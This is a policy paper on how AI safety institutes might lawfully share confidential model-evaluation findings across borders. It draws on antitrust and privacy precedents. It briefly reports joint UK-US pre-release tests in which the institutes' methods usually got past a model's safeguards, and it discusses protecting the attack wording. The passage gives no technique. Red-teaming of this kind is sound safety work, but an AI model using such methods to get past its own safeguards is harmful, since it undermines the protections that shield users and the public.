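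The European Commission described this more restrictively in *EU and UK conclude technical negotiations for a future competition cooperation agreement*, saying that companies' consent would "continue to be required" for confidential information. The agreement's text leaves whether consent is required to each side's domestic law. The law firm Freshfields notes that authorities have routinely asked companies for waivers since Brexit, and sees the agreement as formalising that practice.

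After a transfer, the recipient may use the information to enforce competition law, and for anything else only with the sender's consent. It may use the information as evidence only on the subject for which the sender originally obtained it. It needs the sender's written approval to pass the information to another domestic body, and it may not pass it to a foreign body that is not a competition authority. If the recipient's own law requires disclosure, the recipient must tell the sender promptly and work with the sender to release as little as possible. It must also report any accidental disclosure. These protections continue after the agreement ends.

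Britain's Competition and Markets Authority therefore could not pass a Commission document about an AI company to UK AISI without first asking the Commission. An agreement between UK AISI and the EU AI Office could borrow most of these clauses, but its limit on how information may be used would have to replace "enforcing competition laws" with something like "assessing and reducing risks from AI models". That wording would allow the information to be used both to get a model fixed and to fine its developer.

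### The 23andMe investigation

The privacy regulators of Britain and Canada have shown how a memorandum can work alongside a statute. In 2023, attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter accounts at 23andMe, an American genetic testing company, and obtained data on nearly 7 million people, including their ancestry and relatives. The two regulators opened a joint investigation in June 2024.

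Each had its own legal basis for sharing. Canada's federal privacy law lets the Privacy Commissioner give a foreign body with similar functions information relevant to that body's investigation. The Commissioner must first have a written arrangement that limits the disclosure to what is necessary, restricts how the recipient uses the information, and requires the recipient to keep it confidential and not pass it on without the Commissioner's express consent. The Commissioner therefore could not use this power without the memorandum or a similar document, though the memorandum would authorise nothing by itself.

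In Britain, the Information Commissioner's staff commit an offence if they disclose confidential information about a business without lawful authority. They have that authority when the disclosure is necessary for the Commissioner's functions, which include helping foreign privacy regulators.

The regulators announced they would pool their resources and expertise, while each investigated compliance with its own law. Their public statements describe the security failures they found, such as not requiring two-step login, but do not list the documents they exchanged.

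The British and Canadian regulators announced their results together on 17 June 2025. The British regulator fined 23andMe £2.31 million over failures that affected about 155,000 people in the United Kingdom. The Canadian regulator found that the company had broken Canadian law, with almost 320,000 people affected there, but had no power to fine it. Working together gave the regulators a shared understanding of the facts but did not change their powers. Likewise, if UK AISI and the EU AI Office investigated a model together, only the Office could penalise the developer.

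### The AI memoranda

UK AISI has announced partnerships with several counterparts. The best known is the one the UK and US governments agreed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information about all of their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

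Because of the word "contracts", each institute's agreements with developers take priority over the memorandum. If a developer's contract with UK AISI bans disclosure to anyone, the partnership does not create an exception for the US institute. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also mentions shared access to models, which would need the developer's permission for the same reason.

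Australia and Britain signed their memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes joint research and exchanges of information about new capabilities, risks and good practice in testing. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions sharing research findings and possible staff exchanges. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it stood to receive more information than it could provide.

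Canada and Britain began with a ministerial statement in 2024, while they were still working towards a memorandum. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety* promised shared computing resources and secondments, in which staff of one body work temporarily at the other. The renewal of October 2026 goes further on sharing information. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will hold regular exchanges on the most advanced models, explore coordinated evaluations and use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

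| Partnership | What it promises on information | What the governments have published | Confidential company material |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US, April 2024 | Sharing across all the institutes' activities | A summary | Not named, but law and contracts take priority |
| UK-Australia, May 2026 | Capabilities, risks, testing practice and research findings | An overview and a press release | Not mentioned |
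| UK-Canada, renewed October 2026 | Capabilities, risks and methods, with special channels for sensitive reporting | An announcement | Not mentioned |

The full texts may contain more precise terms. A developer that wants to know what UK AISI has promised other governments cannot find out from these summaries and should ask before signing a testing agreement.

No memorandum between UK AISI and the EU AI Office appears to have been published. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested one as a starting point for making the two bodies' test results compatible. The brief describes four possible levels of cooperation. In *collaboration*, staff from both bodies work on the same problem, for example by testing a model that is already on sale. *Coordination* means adjusting separate work to avoid duplication, for example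 by agreeing who will evaluate which systems. *Communication* means exchanging information without expecting the other body to change its plans, and *separation* means working alone.

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend communication for test methods, interpretations of results and ordinary incident reports. They recommend separation for tests that need sensitive information or special model access, risk estimates that involve proprietary data, and highly sensitive incidents such as security breaches at AI companies. Their main reason for separation is that every extra recipient gives attackers another target.

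That advice is sensible for company documents, but it means the two bodies would share least about the most urgent cases. The weakness in the invented case was found by the kind of test that the brief would keep separate. When the brief appeared in March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the EU AI Office none. The Office also could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Now that it can, a short warning from UK AISI is more useful to it.

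### The joint tests of 2024

Joint testing lets two evaluators study the same model without sending each other the developer's files. The developer gives both evaluators access. Each runs its own tests under its own agreement, and they compare their findings as far as those agreements allow.

The British and American institutes jointly tested unreleased AI models twice in late 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October and published a report in November. They then tested OpenAI's o1 and published a report in December, about two weeks after its full release. Both times they gave the developer their findings before the model came out. Both models are long out of date, but few other joint tests of unreleased models have such detailed public records.

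The institutes ran separate tests that complemented each other:

- **Hacking.** The Americans used 40 publicly available challenges. The British used 47, of which they or their contractors had developed 32 privately.
- **Software and AI development.** The Americans used a public set of machine-learning tasks, and the British used private tests of programming and general problem-solving.
- **Biology.** The Americans used a public set of research questions and gave the models specialist software for some of them.
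- **Safeguards.** Both institutes tried to get past Claude's safeguards. The Americans used publicly known methods, while the British added private ones. The o1 report did not cover safeguards.

The o1 model solved 45 percent of the American hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The British institute used a different set, so the two institutes could check whether a result depended on the choice of test. The private challenges also ruled out the possibility that a model had seen the answers during training.

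The safeguard results are the closest precedent for the invented case. Both institutes reported that their methods usually got past the version of Claude's safeguards they had tested. They published this finding without disclosing the British institute's private methods or giving instructions for repeating the most dangerous attacks.

Joint testing still depends on the developer. If it gives the model to UK AISI alone, CAISI has nothing to test. If it gives the model to both under agreements that forbid them to discuss their results, they can test in parallel but can't learn from each other. A developer may also accept joint tests in principle and then give one institute three weeks to test and the other three days.

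UK AISI can make a parallel test more useful by sending CAISI its testing tools. A set of test questions that UK AISI finished before it saw the model cannot contain that developer's secrets. CAISI can run those questions on its own copy of the model and get its own score, so neither body has to disclose a result. Questions that UK AISI wrote after reading the safeguard documents are harder to share, because a capable reader might work out the safeguards' design from them. If the set includes the wording that defeats the safeguards, UK AISI is sending part (d) of its report and must protect it accordingly.

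### Summaries and staff exchanges

UK AISI can also share general lessons from its work, such as how to set up a test, how long it takes and which mistakes to avoid. These lessons are agency information, provided they do not describe the product. After the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were keen to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

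Removing the company's name from a summary is rarely enough to hide its identity. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, and specialists can often recognise a model from its release date, its price or an unusual ability. An agency might safely report that some safeguards work poorly when requests are spread over several messages, but it should leave out which product failed, how often, and how the safeguard works.

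Totals can reveal individual results too. Suppose UK AISI tells its partners in September that it has tested nine models and found serious weaknesses in two, and in October that it has tested ten and found them in three. Anyone who knows which model was tested tenth can work out that it has serious weaknesses. UK AISI could avoid this by reporting only twice a year, and only on groups of at least five models from three or more developers. It should also withhold a total if every model in the group had serious weaknesses, because the total would then reveal each model's result.

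Staff exchanges teach skills that are hard to convey in a document. A CAISI specialist who spends six months in London can learn how UK AISI designs tests and judges ambiguous answers. The exchange creates a legal risk if the visitor also sees a developer's documents, because showing them to someone on loan from a foreign government may itself be a disclosure to that government. The visitor will also remember what was in them after returning home.

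UK AISI could limit a visiting specialist to research that uses published models, or obtain the developer's permission before the specialist joins a confidential test. It should put the specialist's duty of confidence in writing and state that the duty continues after the visit. CAISI should also agree not to question the specialist about individual companies. The antitrust model agreement allows closer involvement. Foreign officials may attend interviews and even question witnesses, but only as far as the host country's law permits.

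### Can a bare warning reveal a secret?

Part (a) of the invented report contains UK AISI's scores and its judgement of the weakness. Without a waiver, UK AISI should not send the exact scores abroad until the model is released. It may be able to share its judgement as a warning, depending on the wording and on what the recipient already knows. The table compares possible warnings, assuming that CAISI has the unreleased model and the EU AI Office does not know it exists.

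| Possible warning | What CAISI learns | What the EU AI Office learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Some current safeguards fail when users word requests in unusual ways." | Almost nothing about this product | Almost nothing about this product |
| "An American developer will soon release a model with weak safeguards." | Probably which model it is | That an unannounced model exists, and roughly when it will appear |
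| "We have serious concerns about this developer's new model. Please test its safeguards." | That UK AISI found a problem | The developer, the model's existence and the problem |
| "The safeguards failed in 70 of 100 attempts." | An exact and confidential result | An exact and confidential result |

A warning that names no company can still identify one by elimination. If the EU AI Office knows that UK AISI works with four developers, and three of them released new models last month, a warning about "an unreleased model" points to the fourth. Even a strong suspicion about a launch date could be valuable to a competitor.

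UK AISI also has to find out whether CAISI has the model, but asking CAISI discloses that the model exists. Antitrust agencies recognised this problem, which is one reason the 2020 model agreement and the EU-UK agreement keep even the existence of a request confidential. The simplest solution is for UK AISI to ask the developer which other governments have access. Its testing agreement could require the developer to keep that list up to date.

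Silence can also reveal a result. If UK AISI tells CAISI that it has "no concerns" about nine models and declines to comment on the tenth, CAISI will infer that it has concerns about the tenth. UK AISI should either give its opinion on every model that both bodies are testing, with the developers' knowledge, or not comment routinely on any of them. General notices should go out on a fixed schedule because their timing can also be revealing. If a notice about unusual wording arrives three weeks before a major release, people will try to work out which product prompted it.

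If CAISI already has the model, the warning in the third row carries a low legal risk because it reveals little about the product. Some risk remains because UK AISI knows about the weakness only through confidential access, and the developer could claim that UK AISI used that access for a purpose the developer never agreed to. A contract that makes every finding confidential would forbid even this warning, unless the developer had consented to such warnings in advance.

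The warning should also be specific enough to act on. CAISI has a small budget, and a general request to test the model's safeguards could occupy its staff for weeks. UK AISI could name the general area of danger, such as biology or hacking, and ask CAISI to finish before the release date, which both already know. This would narrow the search without describing the safeguards or the wording that defeats them.

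UK AISI should send the EU AI Office only the general notice in the first row until the developer announces the model. After receiving the notice, the Office might check how several companies handle unusual wording, though it would have no reason to hurry. After the announcement, UK AISI can name the model and recommend a test, if its contract allows.

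## Statutes and treaties that permit sharing without consent

A general warning often leaves out the details that the recipient most needs. To send those details without the developer's permission, an evaluator would need a statutory gateway, which is a provision of law that lets an agency disclose protected information to a named kind of recipient without the owner's consent. A treaty can do the same if the country's law gives treaties that effect. Legislatures wrote the existing gateways for antitrust and consumer protection agencies, and most of them have similar parts:

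- **Permitted recipients.** The law names the foreign bodies that may receive information, or describes them by their functions.
- **Purposes.** The recipient may use the information only for certain tasks.
- **Assurances.** The recipient promises to protect the information, and the sender checks that it can.
- **Reciprocity.** The recipient's country offers similar help in return.
- **Exclusions.** Some material may never pass through the gateway.
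- **Penalties.** Officials who disclose information in any other way face punishment, and a foreign agency that breaks its promises may receive nothing more.

A gateway normally permits disclosure without requiring it, so an agency can still refuse a request.

### The American antitrust Act of 1994

The U.S. *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994* lets the Justice Department and the FTC give evidence from their investigations to foreign antitrust authorities. The two agencies can also gather new evidence for a foreign authority, even about conduct that is legal in the United States.

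Before any evidence can move, the United States must sign a mutual assistance agreement with the foreign government or authority. The Justice Department has to publish the proposed text at least 45 days beforehand and invite comments, or the agreement has no effect. The agreement must include these terms:

- The foreign authority will offer help comparable to the help it receives.
- It will protect the evidence at least as well as American law does.
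- It will use the evidence only to enforce antitrust law, unless the American agency consents in writing to another important law enforcement use.
- It will return the evidence and all copies when its case ends.
- It will promptly report any breach of confidentiality, and the American agency will tell whoever supplied the evidence.
- The agreement will end if a breach occurs and nobody takes adequate action to limit the harm and prevent another.

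For each request, the American agency must also decide that the foreign authority will keep this evidence confidential and that sharing it is in the American public interest. One factor is whether the foreign government has a commercial stake that could benefit, such as ownership of a competitor. Companies cannot challenge these decisions in court.

The Act excludes everything companies file under the American law that requires them to report large mergers in advance. The exclusion does not cover evidence the agencies obtain in other ways, such as documents they demand in a cartel investigation. The Act also excludes classified information, information awaiting a classification decision, and most grand jury evidence.

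The 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia appears to be the only one made under the Act. Australia was well placed to sign because a 1992 law already let it gather evidence for foreign business regulators, so it could promise comparable help. Many other governments would have had to change their secrecy laws first. The European Commission, for example, still needed companies' consent to share their information.

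The clause on other law enforcement uses was another obstacle. Because the agreements are reciprocal, a foreign government could expect the United States to want the same option, and American prosecutors might then use its antitrust evidence in an unrelated case. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review antitrust law, recommended clarifying that agreements do not need this clause. Congress does not appear to have acted on this.

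The Act required only one report to Congress on how it was working, due in late 1997. The Australian agreement did not yet exist, so the report could not cover any exchanges under it.

### The SAFE WEB Act

The FTC also protects American consumers from fraud, and it has a much simpler gateway for that work. Previously, it could share confidential evidence only with other American enforcers. FTC's *The U.S. SAFE WEB Act* (2009) gives the example of a seller of fake cures who has a partner in Australia. The FTC could shut down the American websites, but could not give the Australian authority evidence it had obtained through a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or answers. The US SAFE WEB Act, passed in December 2006, removed this restriction.

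The Act does not require a prior agreement between governments. The main condition, according to FTC (2023), is that the foreign agency must certify that it will keep the material confidential and use it only to investigate or prosecute fraud, deception or other practices "substantially similar" to those that the FTC's own laws prohibit. The recipient can be a civil regulator or a police force. The Act excludes antitrust files and bars the FTC from sharing with agencies from countries that the US government has found to support terrorism repeatedly.

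By June 2023 the FTC had shared information in response to 175 requests from 43 agencies in 20 countries. It had also issued more than 140 civil investigative demands on behalf of foreign agencies. The FTC says it increasingly uses these powers, but its file-sharing figures do not clearly support that. It answered 38 requests in roughly the first three years, or about 13 a year, and then about 10 or 11 a year.

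Agencies that shared evidence often received more in return. In an early case against an international spam network that sold bogus medicines, the FTC sent its files to authorities in New Zealand and Australia. The New Zealand authority used them to search several premises and then told the FTC more about the scheme. The FTC won a $15.15 million judgment against the main defendant and his company, and New Zealand reached settlements with three defendants.

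The Ashley Madison investigation is a closer comparison for AI evaluators because it concerned a technical failure at one company that affected people in many countries. In July 2015 hackers broke into the Toronto-based dating site's network and exposed the account and profile information of 36 million users. The FTC used the SAFE WEB Act to share information with the Canadian and Australian privacy regulators, which both contributed to the FTC's investigation. Each authority applied its own law and reached its own settlement with the company. The FTC settled in December 2016, about 17 months after the breach. Such cooperation can establish what went wrong, but at that pace it would be far too slow to provide a warning before a model's release.

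The Act is also due to expire on 30 September 2027. Congress renewed it in 2012 and 2020 but appears not to have done so since. The FTC has repeatedly asked Congress to make the Act permanent, and reported in 2009 that the expiry date was already making cooperation harder because foreign partners worried that the Act's powers would lapse.

### Part 9 of the UK Enterprise Act

Under Part 9 of Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, a public authority that obtains information about a business through its competition or consumer work may not disclose it while the business exists, unless Part 9 permits the disclosure. An official who breaks this ban can go to prison for up to two years.

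The original exception for foreign authorities covered criminal cases, as well as civil cases about competition or consumer protection, according to the official notes on the *Enterprise Act 2002*. Parliament replaced it in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. The new version, in force since January 2025 according to Better Regulation's *Overseas disclosures for both overseas and domestic purposes*, contains three gateways:

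- **Section 243A** applies when a disclosure helps both the British authority and the foreign one, for example because they are investigating the same merger.
- **Section 243B** applies when a disclosure helps only the foreign authority.
- **Section 243C** applies when a minister has formally designated a cooperation arrangement with the foreign country or authority, and the disclosure serves a purpose that the arrangement permits.

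Under the first two gateways, the British authority must consider whether the foreign country protects confidential information about as well as Britain does. If only the foreign authority benefits, the British authority must also consider how serious the case is and whether it could expect similar help in return. A poor answer on one of these factors does not automatically prevent the disclosure. A minister can block a disclosure if it would be better for Britain or a third country to handle the case. Under the designated route, the minister checks the foreign country's protections once, before any exchange. The UK government's *International cooperation on competition and consumer law enforcement* explains that the power to block individual disclosures then no longer applies.

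A foreign authority that receives information under section 243A or 243B needs the sender's consent to use it in another case or pass it on, and even with consent may do so only for certain purposes. These restrictions do not apply if the recipient's own law requires the use or disclosure. According to the CMA's *Transparency and disclosure*, the British regulator expects a foreign authority in that situation to warn it quickly, so that the two authorities can try to limit the harm.

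The British gateways are broader than the American Act of 1994 because they cover merger files that an authority has obtained since July 2021. Sections 243A and 243B exclude information from market investigations, in which the CMA examines how a whole industry works, but section 243C does not. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *EU UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026), section 243C was preparation for this year's competition agreement between Britain and the EU. The CMA could use section 243C to exchange information under that agreement only after a minister designated the agreement in regulations.

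### The EU-Switzerland agreement

The EU's early competition agreements, with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, expressly excluded the exchange of protected information, according to the European Parliament's *EU/Switzerland Agreement* (2012). The agreement the EU signed with Switzerland in May 2013 was the first to allow it, and the Council approved that agreement in 2014.

The EU-Switzerland competition cooperation agreement sets stricter rules for sending evidence than for discussing it. Officials may discuss any information they need for their cooperation, including what they learned by using their investigative powers, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition law cooperation agreement EU-Switzerland* (2012) noted of the draft. They may send documents without the company's consent only if both authorities are investigating the same or related conduct. The authority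 that wants the documents must ask in writing, and the other authority may send only what it already has.

Officials still need a company's written consent to share, or even discuss, what it supplied in a leniency application or in settlement talks. They may not exchange material protected by legal privilege or the right against self-incrimination. The recipient may use the evidence only to enforce competition law against the same or related conduct, and may not use it to punish individuals.

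| Gateway | Possible recipients | Prior agreement | Main exclusions | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust Act of 1994 | Foreign antitrust authorities | Required, with public notice | Merger notifications, most grand jury evidence, classified information | One agreement, with Australia |
| US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 | Foreign law enforcement agencies | Not required; the agency certifies each request | Antitrust files | 175 requests by June 2023 |
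| UK Enterprise Act, Part 9 | Foreign bodies that enforce competition or consumer law or investigate crime | Required only under section 243C | Market investigations, except under section 243C | No known total |
| EU-Switzerland agreement of 2013 | The European Commission and the Swiss competition authority | The treaty itself | Leniency and settlement material without consent, privileged material | No known total |

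### Why the FTC used one gateway and not the other

The FTC can use both American gateways, but their records are very different, perhaps because foreign agencies needed help with fraud more often. The FTC received more than 76,000 complaints about cross-border fraud in 2008, and far fewer cartels are ever discovered. But antitrust authorities also wanted each other's evidence, and about half of those that answered the 2019 survey had used waivers to share it in cartel cases.

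Distrust of foreign agencies does little to explain why Canada and the United Kingdom have no agreements under the 1994 Act. The FTC has sent consumer files to Canada's Competition Bureau and the UK's CMA, which also enforce their countries' antitrust laws, so it evidently trusted them with confidential evidence.

Waivers are a better explanation, at least for mergers. Companies seeking merger approval will often sign a waiver, but fraudsters will not, so consumer agencies had more need of a gateway. Waivers do not explain the lack of exchanges about cartels, because suspected members often refuse to sign them. Foreign governments may have worried about exposing their own companies to American lawsuits, in which cartel victims can recover three times their losses, but it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

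The difference in procedure probably mattered most. Under the SAFE WEB Act, the FTC can answer a request once a foreign agency certifies it. The 1994 Act first requires a published agreement between two countries or authorities whose laws both permit the exchange. The FTC's early experience supports this explanation. By the end of 2009, it had answered 38 requests from 14 agencies while still negotiating the draft consumer protection agreements it had sent to Canada and the European Commission. If it had needed to finish those agreements first, much of the evidence it shared might have arrived too late or not at all.

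### What a gateway for AI evaluators would have to say

UK AISI and CAISI cannot use any of these four gateways. Each applies only to information from particular kinds of competition or consumer work, and most of the recipients are bodies that enforce the law. For example, the FTC could send the CMA a file about an AI company that had lied to its customers. But UK AISI does not test models under any of the laws that Part 9 covers, and CAISI does not investigate crimes or enforce consumer law.

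A new gateway should therefore define recipients by the work they do, for example as public bodies that test advanced AI models for serious risks. The statute could list CAISI and the EU AI Office by name and let ministers add or remove others. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act would need a similar change because it limits recipients to regulatory authorities.

The sender should have to show a safety reason for sharing. A British law could let UK AISI disclose information if it reasonably believes that a model has a serious weakness and that the recipient needs the information to assess or reduce the danger. Sharing to compare test methods, or because another government is curious, would not qualify.

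The statute must also expressly lift the secrecy rules. In Britain, it should provide that a permitted disclosure does not breach a contract or a duty of confidence. In the United States, it would supply the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. Congress should also expressly lift the separate ban on disclosing what companies supply under cooperative research and development agreements, in case the developers' agreements take that form. The 1994 antitrust Act similarly lists the secrecy provisions that do not apply to an exchange.

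A British law that required strict reciprocity could stop UK AISI from warning the EU AI Office, because the Office can send very little company information in return. The approach in section 243B is better because the sender considers reciprocity but can still decide that a warning is worth sending. The new law should also include the 1994 Act's question about foreign commercial interests, because a government that owns part of an AI company or funds a national competitor might be tempted to use another developer's secrets.

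The FTC's experience suggests that the law should also let a recipient certify each request on a short form after the sender has checked the recipient's security once, and that the law should have no expiry date. With an expiry date, partners will hesitate to build secure systems and train staff for exchanges that may soon become illegal.

Penalties would help reassure developers. It could be an offence for British officials to disclose test material outside the gateway, as it is for competition files under Part 9. British courts could rarely punish a careless official in Washington or Brussels, so the sender would need the power to stop all exchanges after a leak. The developer should also have a right to know what leaked, as suppliers of evidence do under the 1994 Act.

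### The invented case under such a law

Suppose Parliament has passed this law and ministers have listed both recipients. UK AISI finds the weakness three weeks before the model's release, and the developer refuses to sign a waiver. If Britain first had to publish an agreement for 45 days, the model would be released before UK AISI could warn the recipients.

UK AISI could send part (a) to both recipients. Whether the score of 70 in 100 belongs to the company or to the agency would no longer matter, because the gateway would cover both. The EU AI Office could also learn that the model exists, which would give it time to prepare. This would reveal the developer's plans, but only to officials who must keep them secret.

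UK AISI has less reason to send the technical documents in part (b), because CAISI can repeat the test without them and the Office can demand them from the developer after the release. UK AISI should therefore withhold part (b) unless a recipient explains why a test without the documents would fail. For example, if CAISI tried the new wording and got a different result, its staff might need to know which version of a filter UK AISI had tested.

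The gateway would not override data protection law, so UK AISI would still redact the logs in part (c). But the statute could make an urgent transfer of personal data easier to justify by stating that preventing serious harm from AI models is an important public interest. UK AISI would then have a firmer basis for telling CAISI if the logs included the name of a person whose account an attacker was about to misuse.

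Part (d) needs stricter treatment because even a short leak could be dangerous. The law could exclude attack details from ordinary exchanges and share them only with named specialists who need them to check a fix. CAISI might qualify if the developer had asked it to confirm that a new safeguard worked. The EU AI Office could at first receive the scores and a general description of the attack. If a government classified part (d), the ordinary gateway should no longer cover it.

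UK AISI should normally tell the developer before sending anything. The CMA generally gives such notice, although the law does not require it, and describes or lists the information it intends to send. It may not give notice if the matter is urgent or if doing so could harm an investigation. In the hypothetical case, UK AISI has time to give the developer 48 hours to correct mistakes and point out secrets that the recipients do not need.

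Legislators must also decide whether the EU AI Office can use the report to fine the developer. A sensible compromise would let the Office act on the warning but require it to gather its own evidence, as in the proposed waiver. The law should not copy Part 9's exception for uses that the recipient's own law requires, because the Office could largely avoid this limit by arguing that its duty to enforce the AI Act requires it to use the report.

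### Would developers stop cooperating?

The main argument against a law that permits sharing without consent is that developers might withdraw their models from testing. Even antitrust authorities, which can compel companies to produce documents, limit how they share material that companies volunteer. The CMA promises not to send leniency material abroad without the applicant's consent, with two exceptions. The agreement between the EU and Switzerland has a similar rule. These authorities evidently expect that companies would report fewer cartels if their confessions could be shared freely.

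The effect on safety depends on which developers withdraw. In the earlier example, UK AISI tested 20 models and found serious weaknesses in four, but the developers let it tell CAISI about only one. Suppose a gateway lets UK AISI report every serious weakness, and the developers of five models withdraw as a result. If one of those five has serious weaknesses, UK AISI finds three weak models instead of four, and CAISI learns about all three. If three of the five have serious weaknesses, UK AISI finds only one weak model, CAISI learns no more than it did before, and neither government knows about the weaknesses in the other three.

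The second outcome is plausible because a developer often has some idea of how well its safeguards work. Withdrawal is also a realistic threat, since UK AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. But developers have their own reasons to want testing. UK AISI and CAISI have found flaws that companies then fixed, and customers and ministers would question a company that suddenly stopped cooperating.

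Another objection is that foreign protection may be weaker in practice than on paper. UK AISI could study American secrecy law and still misjudge who will read a file at CAISI, or whether a court will order its disclosure. The developer would have little control over this, and under the 1994 Act it could not ask a judge to review the agency's decision that a foreign authority was trustworthy. An AI statute could allow a quick court review, but three weeks leave little time for one, and a developer could use the case to delay a warning until after the model's release.

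Both objections are much stronger for technical documents than for test results. A developer risks less when CAISI learns that a safeguard failed than when CAISI receives the safeguard's design. The best first step would be a narrow gateway for sharing scores, judgements and general descriptions of serious weaknesses. Sharing the developer's documents would still require consent. A broader gateway would make more sense if evaluators gained the power to compel testing, because developers could no longer respond by withdrawing access.

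Lawmakers in the United States and Australia could add a gateway to bills they are considering. The US bill would write CAISI into law. Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would make independent evaluation compulsory, so a gateway there would depend less on developers' goodwill. A gateway looks less likely in Britain because ministers are not interested in giving UK AISI statutory powers.

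## Rules of enforcement and evaluation networks

Memoranda and gateways mostly connect two agencies or two countries. The International Network's ten members would have to negotiate 45 separate arrangements to cover every pair. A network can replace them with one set of rules on what members may send, how they must protect it and what they may use it for.

Sharing with many agencies also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak is about 2 percent with two recipients and almost 9 percent with nine. Membership can also change, so a company that agrees to share with "the members" may not know who they will be next year.

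The most important legal difference between networks is whether their rules bind the members. Legislation gives members of a binding network the power to exchange protected information and requires them to keep it secret. Members of a voluntary network agree on procedures, but each can share only what its own law and its promises to companies already allow.

### The EU competition network

The European Competition Network consists of the European Commission and the competition authorities of the 27 member states. Its legal basis is Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since May 2004.

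Article 12 of the regulation lets these authorities send each other any matter of fact or law, including confidential information, and use it as evidence. They do not need the company's consent or a separate agreement. The *Spanish Banks* case showed that, under the older rules, national authorities could not use certain information from the Commission as evidence.

Article 12 controls what the recipient does with the information:

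- The recipient may use it as evidence only to apply the EU's rules on cartels and abuse of market power, or national competition law in the same case if the outcome is the same.
- The evidence must concern the subject for which the sender collected it.
- The recipient may use it to punish an individual only if the sender's law has similar penalties, or if the sender respected that person's rights as fully as the recipient's own law requires. Evidence that qualifies only because of this equal protection cannot support a prison sentence.

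If the Dutch authority collects a company's emails while investigating a lift cartel, it can send them to the German authority for a case about the same cartel. The German authority could not use them to prove that the company had also fixed steel prices, though the emails might give it a reason to investigate.

Article 28 adds a duty of professional secrecy. Officials of the Commission and the national authorities, and people working under their supervision, may not disclose protected information they acquired or exchanged under the regulation. The duty applies to every recipient of a document, so the sender does not have to negotiate secrecy each time.

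These powers apply only to the cases and authorities that the regulation covers. It does not cover merger reviews, so national authorities still rely on waivers to discuss merging companies' confidential information with each other. Britain's CMA lost access to the network when the Brexit transition ended in December 2020, even though its staff and security had not changed.

Leniency material has extra protection because a company that confesses to one authority has no automatic immunity from the others. Under a 2004 Commission notice, members may learn that a leniency case exists, but they may not use that notification to open their own investigation. An authority normally needs the applicant's consent to send what the applicant supplied, unless the same company has also applied to the recipient for leniency or the recipient promises in writing not to use the material to punish the applicant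 or its staff. A 2019 directive set a stricter legal rule for leniency statements, which an authority may send only with consent or if the company has applied to both authorities and can no longer withdraw.

An AI network could offer developers the same written promise not to punish them. The recipient should still be able to open its own investigation, as in the proposed waiver.

### Cooperation between EU privacy authorities

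The GDPR creates another binding network. When a company handles personal data in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the case. For many large American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

Article 60 of the GDPR requires the lead authority and the other authorities concerned to exchange all relevant information, whereas most legal gateways for sharing information only permit an exchange. The lead authority sends the others a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, issues a binding decision.

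Article 61 requires an authority to answer another's request for help within a month. The authority receiving the request can refuse only if it lacks the necessary powers or if helping would break the law. The requesting authority may use the answer only for the purpose it stated. Article 62 covers joint operations, in which staff from one authority can take part in another's investigation.

Cases under the GDPR's cooperation rules can still be slow. Ireland began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018 and sent its draft decision to the other data protection authorities two years later. Eight of them objected, and the European Data Protection Board ruled on the dispute in July 2021. That September, almost three years after the investigation began, Ireland announced a fine of €225 million. It had proposed €30 million to €50 million before the other authorities objected.

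The authorities have also clashed with complainants over confidentiality. The GDPR requires officials to keep professional secrets but leaves many details to national law, including what the parties to a case may do with the file. In October 2021 the Austrian campaign group noyb published an Irish draft decision about Facebook, which it had received through the Austrian authority. The Irish regulator asked noyb to remove the document, but noyb refused, arguing that Austrian law allowed it to use the document freely. The next month the regulator asked noyb to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it would share more of the file.

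The EU adopted a procedural regulation in November 2025 to deal with both problems. It gives the lead authority 15 months to prepare a draft decision, extendable by up to 12 months in complex cases, or 12 months under a simpler procedure. The lead authority must also share a summary of the main issues early, so that disagreements emerge before it finishes its work. The regulation also sets common rules on access to the file and on confidential information in it. It applies from April 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

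AI evaluators could adopt the duty to answer, but with a much shorter deadline. In the invented case, UK AISI has three weeks until the release, so an authority that took its full month would answer after the model went on sale. The noyb dispute also suggests that an AI network should decide in advance whether a developer, a complainant or a court may see material from another member.

### Voluntary privacy networks

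Outside the EU, privacy authorities rely mainly on voluntary networks. The largest numbers of members belong to the parts that carry no secrets.

The Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) began in 2010. It had 59 member authorities in 43 jurisdictions by 2016, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DPAs’ Enforcement Network grows in numbers and reach*. Members hold regular calls and run an annual "sweep", in which they all check companies' practices on one topic. GPEN's online forum and document library accept only non-confidential material, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Enforcement cooperation repository / Enforcement cooperation resources*.

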